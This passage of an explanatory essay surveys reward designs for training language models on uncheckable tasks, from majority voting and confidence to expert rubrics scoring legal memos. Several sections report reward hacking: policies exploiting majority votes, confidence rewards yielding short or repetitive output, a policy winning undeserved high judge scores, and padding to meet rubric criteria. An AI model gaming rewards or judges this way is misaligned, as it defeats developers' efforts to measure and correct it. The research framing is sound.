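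He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why more training doesn't correct a wrong majority. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training continued until the policy had fully adapted to one vote, p would rise to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current policy. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer 35 percent, and various others 25 percent. With β = 1, three such updates take the wrong answer from 40 to 64, 83 and 93 percent. The right answer drops from 35 to 21, 10 and 4 percent. Real training takes smaller steps, but in the same direction.

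Once the right answer has disappeared from the samples, no judge can pick it out. A common remedy is to reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves for a simplified model of training that a bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't lift it above a more popular wrong one. In the paper's experiment on a standard set of mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and preserved more right answers, but the policy was less accurate on a single try than with voting alone. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly notes that other safeguards leave the reward tied to the model's own distribution of answers.

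He and colleagues tuned the settings of five rewards of this kind, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. With 128 or fewer training problems, the policy stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it learned to exploit the majority vote. In one run, the majority answer was initially wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, yet the policy still improved on two other contests. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. On problems where the model already favors the right answer, it helps to make the model favor that answer more strongly.

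Some early gains may also have little to do with the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Shafayat and colleagues used. Random rewards raised its accuracy on one benchmark by 21.4 points, while rewards based on real answers raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. One suspected cause is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete more than half of them from their opening words. Shafayat and colleagues tested on different contests, so this casts only partial doubt on their gains, and it doesn't explain the collapse.

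A small amount of outside information can help a lot. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, answers to 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a Lean proof check on the majority answer worked almost exactly as well as a full answer key.

Voting is hard to apply to a legal memo even before any collapse, because a memo has no final answer to count. A program could extract the limitation period from 32 memos and vote on it. But if 30 memos overlook a controlling case and two discuss it, a vote on whether to mention the case penalizes the two good memos.

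### Confidence

A model's confidence is easier to use as a reward for open-ended work, because measuring it doesn't require a final answer. One common measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. A confidence reward is the negative of the average entropy over the whole output, or a similar quantity.

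In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on mathematics with three such rewards. Models that had only learned to predict text generally improved for about 20 steps, then declined and eventually fell below where they had started. One mathematics-specialised model kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. The early improvement came mostly from following the required answer format. Later, the models used fewer words like "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step, so the reward was training them to reconsider less.

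How confidence is calculated determines how training goes wrong. In experiments by He and colleagues, a reward based on the probability of the whole output produced very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewards based on average entropy over the output led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

Combining confidence with a program verifier does not solve this. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a bonus for outputs to which a fixed reference model assigned high probability, given only when the output had already earned a reward from the verifier. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

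These rewards contain almost no human judgment beyond what the model absorbed from its training text, so they can miss errors. A legal memo full of standard phrases is easy for the model to predict even if it gives the wrong limitation period.

### A model's own verdict

In self-rewarding, the policy grades its own output. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a number puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The policy's grades became less accurate around step 200, apparently because it was exploiting them, but then recovered, and its actual accuracy on the puzzle kept rising. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. The same model without instruction training learned with one wording of the grading prompt but not with another.

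Work that no program can check is a harder test of the third premise. *RLLM*, a Meta project by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 1,000 requests from real users. The model wrote several answers to each request, then compared them in pairs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. It judged every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. Training on these scores raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, from 37.5 to 43.9 percent. With a leading preference model as the grader instead, the win rate reached 43.0 percent. Nobody had written criteria for these requests or compared the answers, so a model can sometimes improve without human labour specific to the task.

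This result calls for caution because a small model has a lot of room to improve, and because GPT-4o picked the winners, so the policy may have learned to write what model judges score highly. Gupta and Joshi report that another policy's outputs got undeserved high scores from both the judge it trained against and a stronger judge held back for evaluation, with a win rate of 89.6 percent on a creative-writing test. Self-rewarding also still relies on some human judgment, through the grading prompt and whatever earlier training shaped how the model grades answers.

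Whitehouse and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B improved at mathematics when it graded its own solutions. Training it to grade them better raised its accuracy as a judge only from 56.6 to 56.9 percent and did not improve the policy further. Self-Trained Verification did teach small models to judge their own attempts, but it required reference solutions.

### Preference models and larger judges

A preference model, the reward model of RLHF, gets its information from people's choices between two answers. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

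1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead thus means a 73 percent chance that people prefer the answer, and a two-point lead means an 88 percent chance. Developers still need human graders, because every comparison is a judgment by a person, but they can ask graders for a preference without asking for reasons.

A preference model's scores become unreliable when the policy writes things unlike anything in the training comparisons. People who choose between two chat answers may also reward tone and completeness more than correct reasoning, and the model then learns the same preference.

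Whitehouse and colleagues replace the preference model with a language model that reasons before it gives a score. They train this judge first:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each training problem.
2. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels each answer correct or incorrect.
3. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reasons about each answer and gives a verdict. It earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
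4. The trained judge then supplies the reward for the policy.

The table compares graders used to train the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems. A program can't reliably compare the answers to these problems, which are often long expressions, and none of the graders saw a reference answer. The mathematics score is the average over five contests. The physics problems come from a field that was not in the training set.

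| Grader | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Preference model, Athene | 29.8 | 13.2 |
| Preference model, Skywork | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained as a judge | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 | 18.8 |

Skywork barely helped even though it led a public ranking of preference models, so a good score on fixed test data is a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training. Even before it was trained as a judge, Qwen3-32B graded mathematics slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model that labelled its training data. Training widened the lead, but only when the judge was trained on this policy's answers rather than those of other models.

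The policy scored only 35.7 on the same problems when a rule-based program rewarded it by comparing final answers with reference answers, against 43.2 with a trained judge. A model can therefore check much of the mathematics that a program can't, and no person has to grade anything.

This is hard to apply to legal memos because of the labels. A strong model's judgment of a final answer in mathematics is close to ground truth, but its judgment of a memo is an opinion. A company training the strongest model also has no stronger model to provide labels. It could pay lawyers to label memos instead, and the labels would then reflect human judgment.

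### The likelihood of a reference answer

Many open-ended tasks come with a good example answer, such as a memo written by a senior lawyer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested rewards that use such an example as a reference answer, without a judge. The policy writes out its reasoning, and a program then calculates the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward. The policy doesn't have to write its own answer, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

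Plain probability is useless as a reward for long answers. Suppose a reference memo has 500 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole memo then has a probability of 0.5^500, or about 10^−151. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.55 raises the memo's to about 10^−130, which is still practically zero. The natural logarithms of the two numbers are −347 and −299, a difference large enough to learn from. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which would enlarge the tiny differences between plain probabilities, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out that step.

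On mathematics problems with short answers, the logarithmic reward did as well as or better than right-or-wrong rewards. On long answers that no program can check, the policy learned nothing from plain probability as a reward, and the logarithmic reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference text. The policy's reasoning shrank early in training and stayed very short, so in effect it went back to imitating the reference text. Measures that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

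The human judgment in this reward comes from the reference memo, so the policy learns its author's phrasing and ordering along with the legal analysis. Reasoning that leads to an equally sound memo with a different structure gets a lower reward. Gupta and Joshi note that such rewards also give too little credit for correct paraphrases of shorter answers. Writing a rubric lets an expert separate what any good memo needs from the incidental choices that a single reference memo mixes in.

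### A critic with an outside check

A reward can also come from checking one likely error at a time. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. A generator writes a short biography, and a critic names the fact most likely to be wrong. An outside validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If it is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; if it is right, the rewards are reversed. Because both models keep training, the critic has to find new weaknesses as the generator fixes old ones.

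An output meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a critic that always found that requirement would make every other check unnecessary. Wu and colleagues call each requirement a rubric, but nobody writes a list in advance because the critic proposes a new requirement for each output.

The critic method raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed almost six times as many checks. Training with a preference model reached 72.3 percent, and on four-sentence biographies it made the policy less accurate than before training. The critic method also beat earlier methods on programming tasks, where a validator ran the test that the critic proposed.

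This gets around a weakness of models as judges. The critic doesn't have to be right every time, because the validator throws out its false alarms. But the validator needs a source to check against, and people have to supply it. Wikipedia's editors do so for the biographies, and a legal memo could be checked against a court database or a statute book. A critic could then expose an invented case or the wrong limitation period, but the validator couldn't look up whether an argument was unpersuasive. The biography reward also ignores omissions, because the critic can only challenge facts on the page, so a policy could raise its score by leaving out anything doubtful.

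### Results in the world

All the rewards so far come from judging an output before anyone uses it. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn from consequences instead. A system that helps someone get fit could be rewarded based on the person's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor based on the pupil's exam results. They object to expert graders because a policy can't discover a strategy better than the grader can appreciate. Under a rubric for legal memos, for instance, a memo might lose points for a novel argument that would have won in court.

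The objection is a good one, and it applies to rubrics more than to most other rewards in this section. But for much professional work, results arrive late and depend on many other things. Suppose clients win 55 percent of their cases with a good memo and 45 percent with a bad one. If we treat the court as a judge of memos, its J is 0.1, the same as the lenient judge's in the first example. Telling the two kinds of memo apart reliably would take nearly 400 cases of each, and some of those cases would last for years. A policy also cannot try 16 memos on the same lawsuit and see which one wins, so this work fails to meet two of Karpathy's conditions for practice, starting over and making many attempts.

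Results work well as rewards when feedback is fast and plentiful, as with an advertisement that thousands of people see in a day. Somebody still has to decide which result counts. Clicks, sales and complaints can favour different advertisements, and a policy rewarded for clicks will learn to get clicks. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, users set the goal, and their feedback adjusts how the measurements combine into a reward. The expert chooses what to measure instead of judging each output, which takes far less labour but is just as easy to get wrong.

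### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

If training on mathematics and programming also made models better at writing legal memos, developers might not need a reward for memos. This is plausible because writing a memo involves many of the same steps as writing a proof, such as keeping track of conditions, testing a conclusion against the facts, and going back after a mistake. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to go back after mistakes by training on checkable problems.

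Results from Whitehouse and colleagues give this some support. Before they trained it, Qwen3-1.7B, which can answer with or without reasoning first, won 37.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests with reasoning and 27.8 percent without. Part of this difference may come from rewards on checkable problems, which strengthen the habit of reasoning. The comparison is inconclusive, because the model's earlier training may also have included open-ended tasks.

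The physics column of their table is more direct evidence, though physics problems also have right answers. With the best judge, training on mathematics alone raised the physics score by 3.2 points. But the untrained Qwen3-32B judge produced the second-largest gain in mathematics and a gain of less than one point in physics, and the small trained judge raised the mathematics score by 2.6 points while the physics score fell slightly. If skill carries over this unevenly between two technical subjects, training on mathematics seems unlikely to bring a large and dependable benefit to legal writing.

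R1-Zero is the clearest evidence against the idea that gains in mathematics carry over to open-ended tasks. Its accuracy on competition problems rose fivefold, but its writing and its answers to open-ended questions hardly improved. The results of RefineBench suggest a reason. Models there improved most when they were shown what the examiners wanted, and training on mathematics doesn't teach a model what a bar examiner expects in an essay.

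Harm can also carry over to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after their training on mathematics had collapsed. Models rewarded for confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those rewarded for matching the majority vote hardly changed. Presumably, the latter had learned to cheat only in the final answer, and their reasoning stayed mostly intact.

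Developers can also turn some open-ended subjects into checkable ones. Nemotron-CrossThink, a project described by He and colleagues, collected questions on law, physics and social science from the web and recast them as multiple choice so that a program could mark the answers. A model trained this way practises choosing the right limitation period from a list, but when it writes a memo it has to realise without a list that the limitation period matters.

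## What a rubric is and how experts write one

A lawyer reading a memo looks for the limitation period even if the client never asked about it. The argument's fourth premise is that specialists can write down such requirements and that a model judge will interpret them roughly as intended.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for one task or a family of related tasks, usually with a weight for each criterion. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark work consistently. For rubrics used with language models, Chen and colleagues add that the criteria should be explicit, organised and independent of one another, and that different graders should get the same result when they check each one.

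Suppose a client found a defect on 3 March 2025 and the statute allows two years to sue. Part of a rubric for the memo might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the limitation period is two years | +10 |
| States that the period began on 3 March 2025 | +8 |
| Advises the client to ask the other side for a written extension | +6 |
| Warns that settlement talks do not stop the clock | +3 |
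| Relies on the law of the wrong state | −4 |

A model judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program combines the weights of the criteria that the memo meets.

A holistic score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether a memo lost points for a wrong date or for dull prose, and a reference answer is only one of many possible good memos. General principles, such as "be accurate and disclose risks", apply to every memo, so a judge can't learn from them that two years is right and four is wrong. Most criteria need a reader, but a program could verify some. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks in science and business, includes the criterion "Keep Task 3 within 100 words total", which a word counter could check.

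### Wording a criterion

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for law and finance, set rules for the experts who wrote its rubrics. Each criterion must be correct, test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information needed to grade it. Together, the criteria must cover everything a perfect answer needs without repeating one another.

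A first draft can easily break several of these rules at once:

> The memo analyses the limitation period correctly and explains it clearly. (+10)

This criterion combines two requirements, so the judge has no right answer for a memo that gives the correct period in a muddled paragraph. "Correctly" leaves the judge to work out the law, and a judge that still uses the rule from before an amendment may approve an answer of four years. Readers will also disagree about "clearly". The first two rows of the table fix this by each giving the judge one fact to look for. If clarity matters too, the lawyer can add a criterion that most readers would grade alike, such as whether the memo gives the filing deadline in its first paragraph.

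Experts often make such mistakes. Reviewers for Wang and colleagues marked 41.4 percent of the experts' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. In one physics task, the reviewer sent the rubric back because several criteria used variables and results from earlier criteria without repeating them. The judge in that benchmark receives only the answer and one criterion, without the original task, so it would have had no definitions for those variables.

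When a criterion contains the right answer, a judge can grade work that it could not do itself. One of the benchmark's chemistry criteria gives the required volume of sodium hydroxide as 0.11938 ± 0.001 litres. The judge only has to find the figure in the answer and check that it falls within the tolerance, which sets how much rounding to allow.

Yes-or-no wording seems to make grading more consistent. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, compared model judges with human graders on long research reports and measured their agreement by macro F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing between two equally common verdicts. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied". Part of that drop is expected, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two.

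*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents software for rubric grading, tested a model judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy, and 38 to 58 percent of the time on four graded scales, where it was usually within one step of the label. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so the comparison between the two formats is suggestive at best.

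Yes-or-no criteria give no partial credit unless the author splits them into smaller ones. One finance criterion in PRBench gives 10 points for listing all four steps of a plan, so an answer that lists three gets no points. Four separate criteria would be fairer and would also follow the benchmark's own rule that each criterion should test one thing.

Rao and Callison-Burch also have the judge grade each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one criterion doesn't influence the next grade, and they let it answer that it cannot assess a criterion. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, short examples inside the criteria raised agreement between judges and people by one to three points, while having a model expand the wording lowered it by about 20.

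### Weights, penalties and shared criteria

Akyürek and colleagues use whole-number weights from −10 to +10, except zero. To make the numbers less arbitrary, an expert first chooses one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then a number within that level. Weights of 8 to 10 are for things an answer fails without, 4 to 7 for things that make it substantially better, and 1 to 3 for optional extras. The negative levels mirror these.

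A response can fail a heavily weighted criterion and still earn most of the points. A memo that gives the wrong limitation period could still meet the other three positive criteria in the table and earn 17 of 27 points, or 63 percent. A memo that gets the law right but leaves out the advice about an extension and the warning about settlement talks would earn 18. Sharma and colleagues therefore label their heaviest criteria mandatory and the rest optional, and they warn that a response scoring 60 percent overall can either have a dangerous gap or just lack polish. The label helps in training only if the scoring rule treats mandatory criteria differently from optional ones.

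Penalties work best when the criterion describes the fault itself. If a lawyer replaced the penalty in the last row of the table with "Does not rely on the law of the wrong state" and gave it +4, a blank page would earn four points instead of none.

Most expert rubrics are written for a single task, which is expensive. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, uses one 100-point rubric for each group of six related tasks. One expert drafts the rubric, and another tries it on all six tasks and looks for gaps and conflicts. A shared rubric can't contain the answer to every case, so the judge also receives the case files. For example, a shared rubric for legal memos would need a criterion like "states the period that the governing statute sets", and the judge would need the statute to apply it.

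### HealthBench and later expert rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known large-scale example of expert rubrics. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and 262 physicians took part. Chen and colleagues classify its rubrics as atomic, meaning each criterion is a single yes-or-no statement. Sharma and colleagues report that agreement between judges and people on HealthBench has a macro F1 of 0.709, somewhat lower than on their own benchmark.

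Other groups have since used similar methods in law, finance and science, typically with fewer tasks but more criteria for each:

| Benchmark | Field | Authors of the rubrics | Tasks | Criteria per task | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 9.7 | – |
| PRBench | Law, finance | 182 professionals | 1,100 | 17.6 | – |
| ProfBench | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | 38 professionals | 80 | 30.6 | 10–20 |
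| ResearchRubrics | Research reports on many subjects | Generalists with a science or engineering background | 101 | 25.7 | about 28 |
| *FinEvo-Bench* | Finance | Two experts per rubric | 120 | 32 in one shared rubric | about 10 |

The hours cover more than writing criteria. In *FinEvo-Bench*, for example, they include preparing the case files and the reference answers.

Wang and colleagues describe the process in most detail. They banned the use of language models throughout, and each task went through these steps:

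1. An expert proposes a task that they might give a junior colleague, and a reviewer asks for changes until it is clear.
2. The expert writes 15 to 60 criteria, with a reason and a level of importance for each.
3. The reviewer marks each criterion as one to keep or one to improve, and the expert revises the list.
4. The expert grades three models' answers against every criterion and briefly justifies each verdict. The reviewer checks these too.

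The last step also tests the rubric, because a criterion that seemed precise may be hard to apply to a real answer.

### What experts add to the task

Much of what a rubric covers may be missing from the question, as in one legal task from PRBench. A New Hampshire man standing in his own driveway filmed a police officer. The officer arrested him, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best way to defend him before trial. The question doesn't mention any case or the Constitution.

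The expert's rubric gives 10 points if "The response cites Glik v. Cunniffe, 655 F.3d 78 (2011)", a federal appeals court decision about recording the police. It gives another 9 points for arguing that the court should dismiss the indictment if it doesn't allege that the man knowingly broke the wiretapping law. A good defence lawyer would think of both without being asked.

The weights reflect how important the expert considers each item. Suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion is worth 3 points, far less than finding the controlling case. The penalties cover mistakes the expert expects. An answer loses points for mentioning a case called State v. Gerring, and for raising stock defences such as the right to a speedy trial. A model that lists every defence it knows would therefore lose points, even though its answer would look thorough to a layperson.

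Models often fail on these unstated points. When Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial research agents in 2025, missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis together accounted for 45 to 50 percent of failures. Most of the implicit requirements the agents missed were optional, so meeting them tended to separate excellent reports from adequate ones. The results fit RefineBench's finding that seeing the criteria raised two models' scores by more than 40 points. But the people who wrote these rubrics were not specialists in each subject, so spotting an unstated requirement doesn't always take a specialist.

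The wiretapping rubric also shows how an expert's priorities can go wrong. Four of its criteria reward nearly the same argument, that the officer could not expect privacy. Three of them are worth 8 points each, and the fourth is also rated critically important. An answer that develops this argument fully can therefore earn more than 30 points, three times what it gets for citing the leading case. The benchmark's rules forbid this overlap, but it remained after review.

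### Disagreement among experts

Experts usually accept one another's criteria. Akyürek and colleagues asked independent specialists to review the finished rubrics, and the specialists endorsed 93.9 percent of the criteria. At that rate, a typical legal rubric of 17 criteria contains about one that another lawyer would reject. Endorsement is a weak test, because it is easier to agree with a sensible criterion than to think of it independently. A stricter test would be to have two experts write separate rubrics for the same task, then check whether both rubrics rank the same answers in the same order.

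Experts agree less on whether an answer meets a criterion. On 101 tasks, pairs of experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of all verdicts were yes, two experts would disagree about one time in five. The best two model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605. On macro F1, another measure of agreement, the experts scored 0.813 with each other. Akyürek and colleagues note that this score and the one for their model judges are both higher than the corresponding scores for HealthBench.

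A model judge that matches this level of agreement grades as well as a second expert by this measure, but no better. Clearer criteria might remove the remaining disagreement, but replacing the model with a person would not.

Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement among human graders, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 on 1,127 verdicts. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two graders. Many of the paper's criteria require a particular figure or fact, which probably explains much of the difference.

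Even a technical criterion can be ambiguous. One of the paper's chemistry criteria asks whether an answer identifies "the mechanism of the ylide formation as SN2 substitution". An ylide is a reactive intermediate, and SN2 is a type of reaction in which one chemical group replaces another. The human grader marked the criterion as met and the model judge marked it as unmet, which the paper counts as the judge's mistake. But in the usual textbook account, the substitution produces a salt, which a base then turns into the ylide. The judge applied the criterion literally, while the expert apparently meant the whole sequence. Naming the salt in the criterion would have avoided the disagreement.

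### Knowledge that resists being written down

High agreement can also come from leaving out the qualities that experts disagree about. Wang and colleagues consider originality and creativity too subjective to measure well, and asked experts to avoid tasks that need creative answers. Only 3 percent of their criteria concern style. Their benchmark shows that experts can write down much of what makes a calculation or a financial analysis correct, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do the same for an inventive deal structure or the right tone in a memo to a frightened client.

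Experts sometimes get around this by giving the judge something to count. A finance rubric in PRBench requires at least three numerical warning signs that a bank is running short of cash. A bank's treasurer presumably cares whether the signs are well chosen, but that is harder to put into a yes-or-no question. As a result, an answer with three mediocre signs may pass this criterion while one with two excellent signs fails.

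For some work, choosing between examples may be easier than writing criteria. A poet may know at once which of two poems is better but struggle to say why. A preference model can learn from such choices. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, who heads Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI, discusses why it pays poets $150 an hour and why AI laboratories need rubrics more than raw text. Mercor has a commercial interest in the rubric claim.

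### What the work costs

AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The report describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist who took a job through Mercor after AI had automated much of the work in her field. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

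Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her which company's model she was training. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a manager announced that it had been cancelled.

Advertised pay for AI training work, which includes more than writing rubrics, varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, gives hourly rates of $170 for experts in condensed matter physics, up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, and up to $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker of job advertisements, compared platforms' rates on 4 December 2026 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. The best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst offered $24.

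The highest rates are not typical. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per person per day, which is less than one hour's pay at the highest rates.

An expert rubric is still expensive. A physics task that takes 15 hours, the middle of the range in ProfBench, costs $2,550 at $170 an hour, and 10,000 such tasks would cost $25.5 million. But grading by hand would soon cost more. At ten minutes an answer, an expert could grade only 90 answers in 15 hours, and a policy that attempts the task 16 times per round would produce more than that in six rounds.

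## How rubric scores become a training reward

A judge that works through a rubric produces a list of verdicts on each output, but GRPO needs a single number. The usual way to get one is to add up weights. One round of training goes like this:

1. A program picks a task and its rubric, and gives the policy only the task.
2. The policy writes several outputs.
3. A model judge decides which criteria each output meets.
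4. A program combines the verdicts and the weights into one reward per output.
5. GRPO uses the rewards to update the policy.

Judging can be very cheap. In a small training run, Rao and Callison-Burch used 50 rounds of 32 tasks each, with eight outputs per task. Their judge gave roughly 95,000 verdicts on these 12,800 outputs for about $12.

### The formula and an example

A common formula for the reward is

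reward = (P + N) / T

where P is the total weight of the positive criteria that the output meets, N is the total weight of the faults that it avoids, and T is the total weight of all the criteria. Minus signs don't count in N or T. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the length of the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues get the same result by wording each fault as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving it a positive weight.

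Suppose the rubric for the limitation memo has four criteria, with weights in parentheses: the memo states the two-year period (5), states when the period began (3), advises the client to ask for a written extension (2), and relies on the law of the wrong state (−4). The absolute values of the weights add up to 14. The policy makes four attempts, writing a memo in each of the first three and nothing in the fourth.

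| Output | Verdicts | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meets the first two criteria, avoids the fault | 5 + 3 + 4 | 12/14 | +1.26 |
| B | Meets all three, commits the fault | 5 + 3 + 2 | 10/14 | +0.63 |
| C | Meets only the third, avoids the fault | 2 + 4 | 6/14 | −0.63 |
| Empty | Meets none, avoids the fault | 4 | 4/14 | −1.26 |

The mean reward is 8/14, so GRPO reinforces A and B. But B relies on the wrong state's law. Every token of an output gets the same advantage, so the update makes B's faulty passage more likely along with its sound ones. The penalty for the error would have to be at least 7 points to pull B below the mean. With a penalty of 1, B would have scored highest.

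Whether a penalty discourages B also depends on the other memos in the group. If the other three had all been as good as A, B would have scored lowest, and the original penalty of 4 would have been enough to discourage it. A mild penalty works worst when most outputs are poor, as they often are early in training, because a thorough memo with a serious fault then scores well relative to the others.

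The empty output earns 4/14 for avoiding the fault, but this is harmless in GRPO, where only score differences within the group matter. Rao and Callison-Burch use a different formula that subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights alone. It gives the four outputs 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which produce the same advantages as in the table. The advantages differ only when an output's penalties exceed the points it earned, because this formula raises negative scores to zero. A memo that commits the fault and gets nothing right would then tie with the empty one, while the first formula would rank it lower.

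### Why partial credit helps

If the judge had passed memos that met every requirement and failed the rest, all four would have failed and the policy would have learned nothing from them. The chance that every attempt in a group gets the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of passing on one attempt and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts and a 10 percent chance of passing, it is 43 percent. A rubric makes ties less likely because it can give different scores to outputs that fail in different ways or to different degrees.

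*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, from the investment company Vanguard, compared a reward based partly on a rubric with a pass-or-fail reward. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked that a judge using them ranked rewrites as the experts had. They then blended the rubric score with a program's measure of how well each query retrieved the answer. Rewards varied within 44 percent of groups with the blended score, compared with 6.5 percent with the pass-or-fail reward.

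The share of answers found in the top three search results was up to 6 percent higher than with pass-or-fail rewards. But the blended reward also included a finer-grained retrieval measure, so the gain can't be attributed to the experts' criteria alone. The researchers had financial documents in mind, but they trained and tested on a public set of general questions.

### Setting the weights

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) gives a rule for setting penalties that would have dealt with memo B. Rubrics usually list many things to include and only a few to avoid, because nobody can list every way to go wrong. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, since each extra sentence might satisfy another criterion and rarely incurs a penalty. To counter this, the paper has a model raise each penalty until the fault loses at least as many points as an output could gain by meeting more of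 the criteria that the penalty protects.

If the wrong law undermines the whole memo, the penalty in the example should rise to 10, the sum of the positive weights. B, which gives the right period and date but relies on the wrong state's law, would then score 10/20, the same as the empty output. C, which contains only the advice about an extension, would score higher, at 12/20. Whether C should rank above B is a legal judgment, and a lawyer who picks weights one at a time may not notice they are making it.

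A criterion's influence on training can also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score when an output meets the criterion minus its average score when the output does not. The criterion's influence is its weight times its reward gain. Suppose a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. For a correct date, it averages 0.95 when the date is there and 0.05 when it isn't. For persuasive reasoning, it averages 0.6 when the reasoning is persuasive and 0.4 when it isn't. If the lawyer gives both criteria a weight of 5, their effective weights are 4.5 and 1, so training will mostly reward the date. With yes-or-no verdicts, reward gain is the same quantity as J in *Rate or Fate?*, the judge's pass rate for right answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones.

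Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain, using a small judge, Mistral-7B, and data that included the correct verdicts. The share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because rescaling magnifies noise on the criteria where the judge is least decisive. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two outputs worked better.

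The 75.3 percent in the same experiment came from scores that measured how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no". When the researchers reduced the scores to plain yes-or-no verdicts, the figure fell to 31.4 percent, and many outputs of different quality tied. Yes-or-no criteria are easier for people and judges to agree on, but a program can still use the judge's degree of confidence in each answer.

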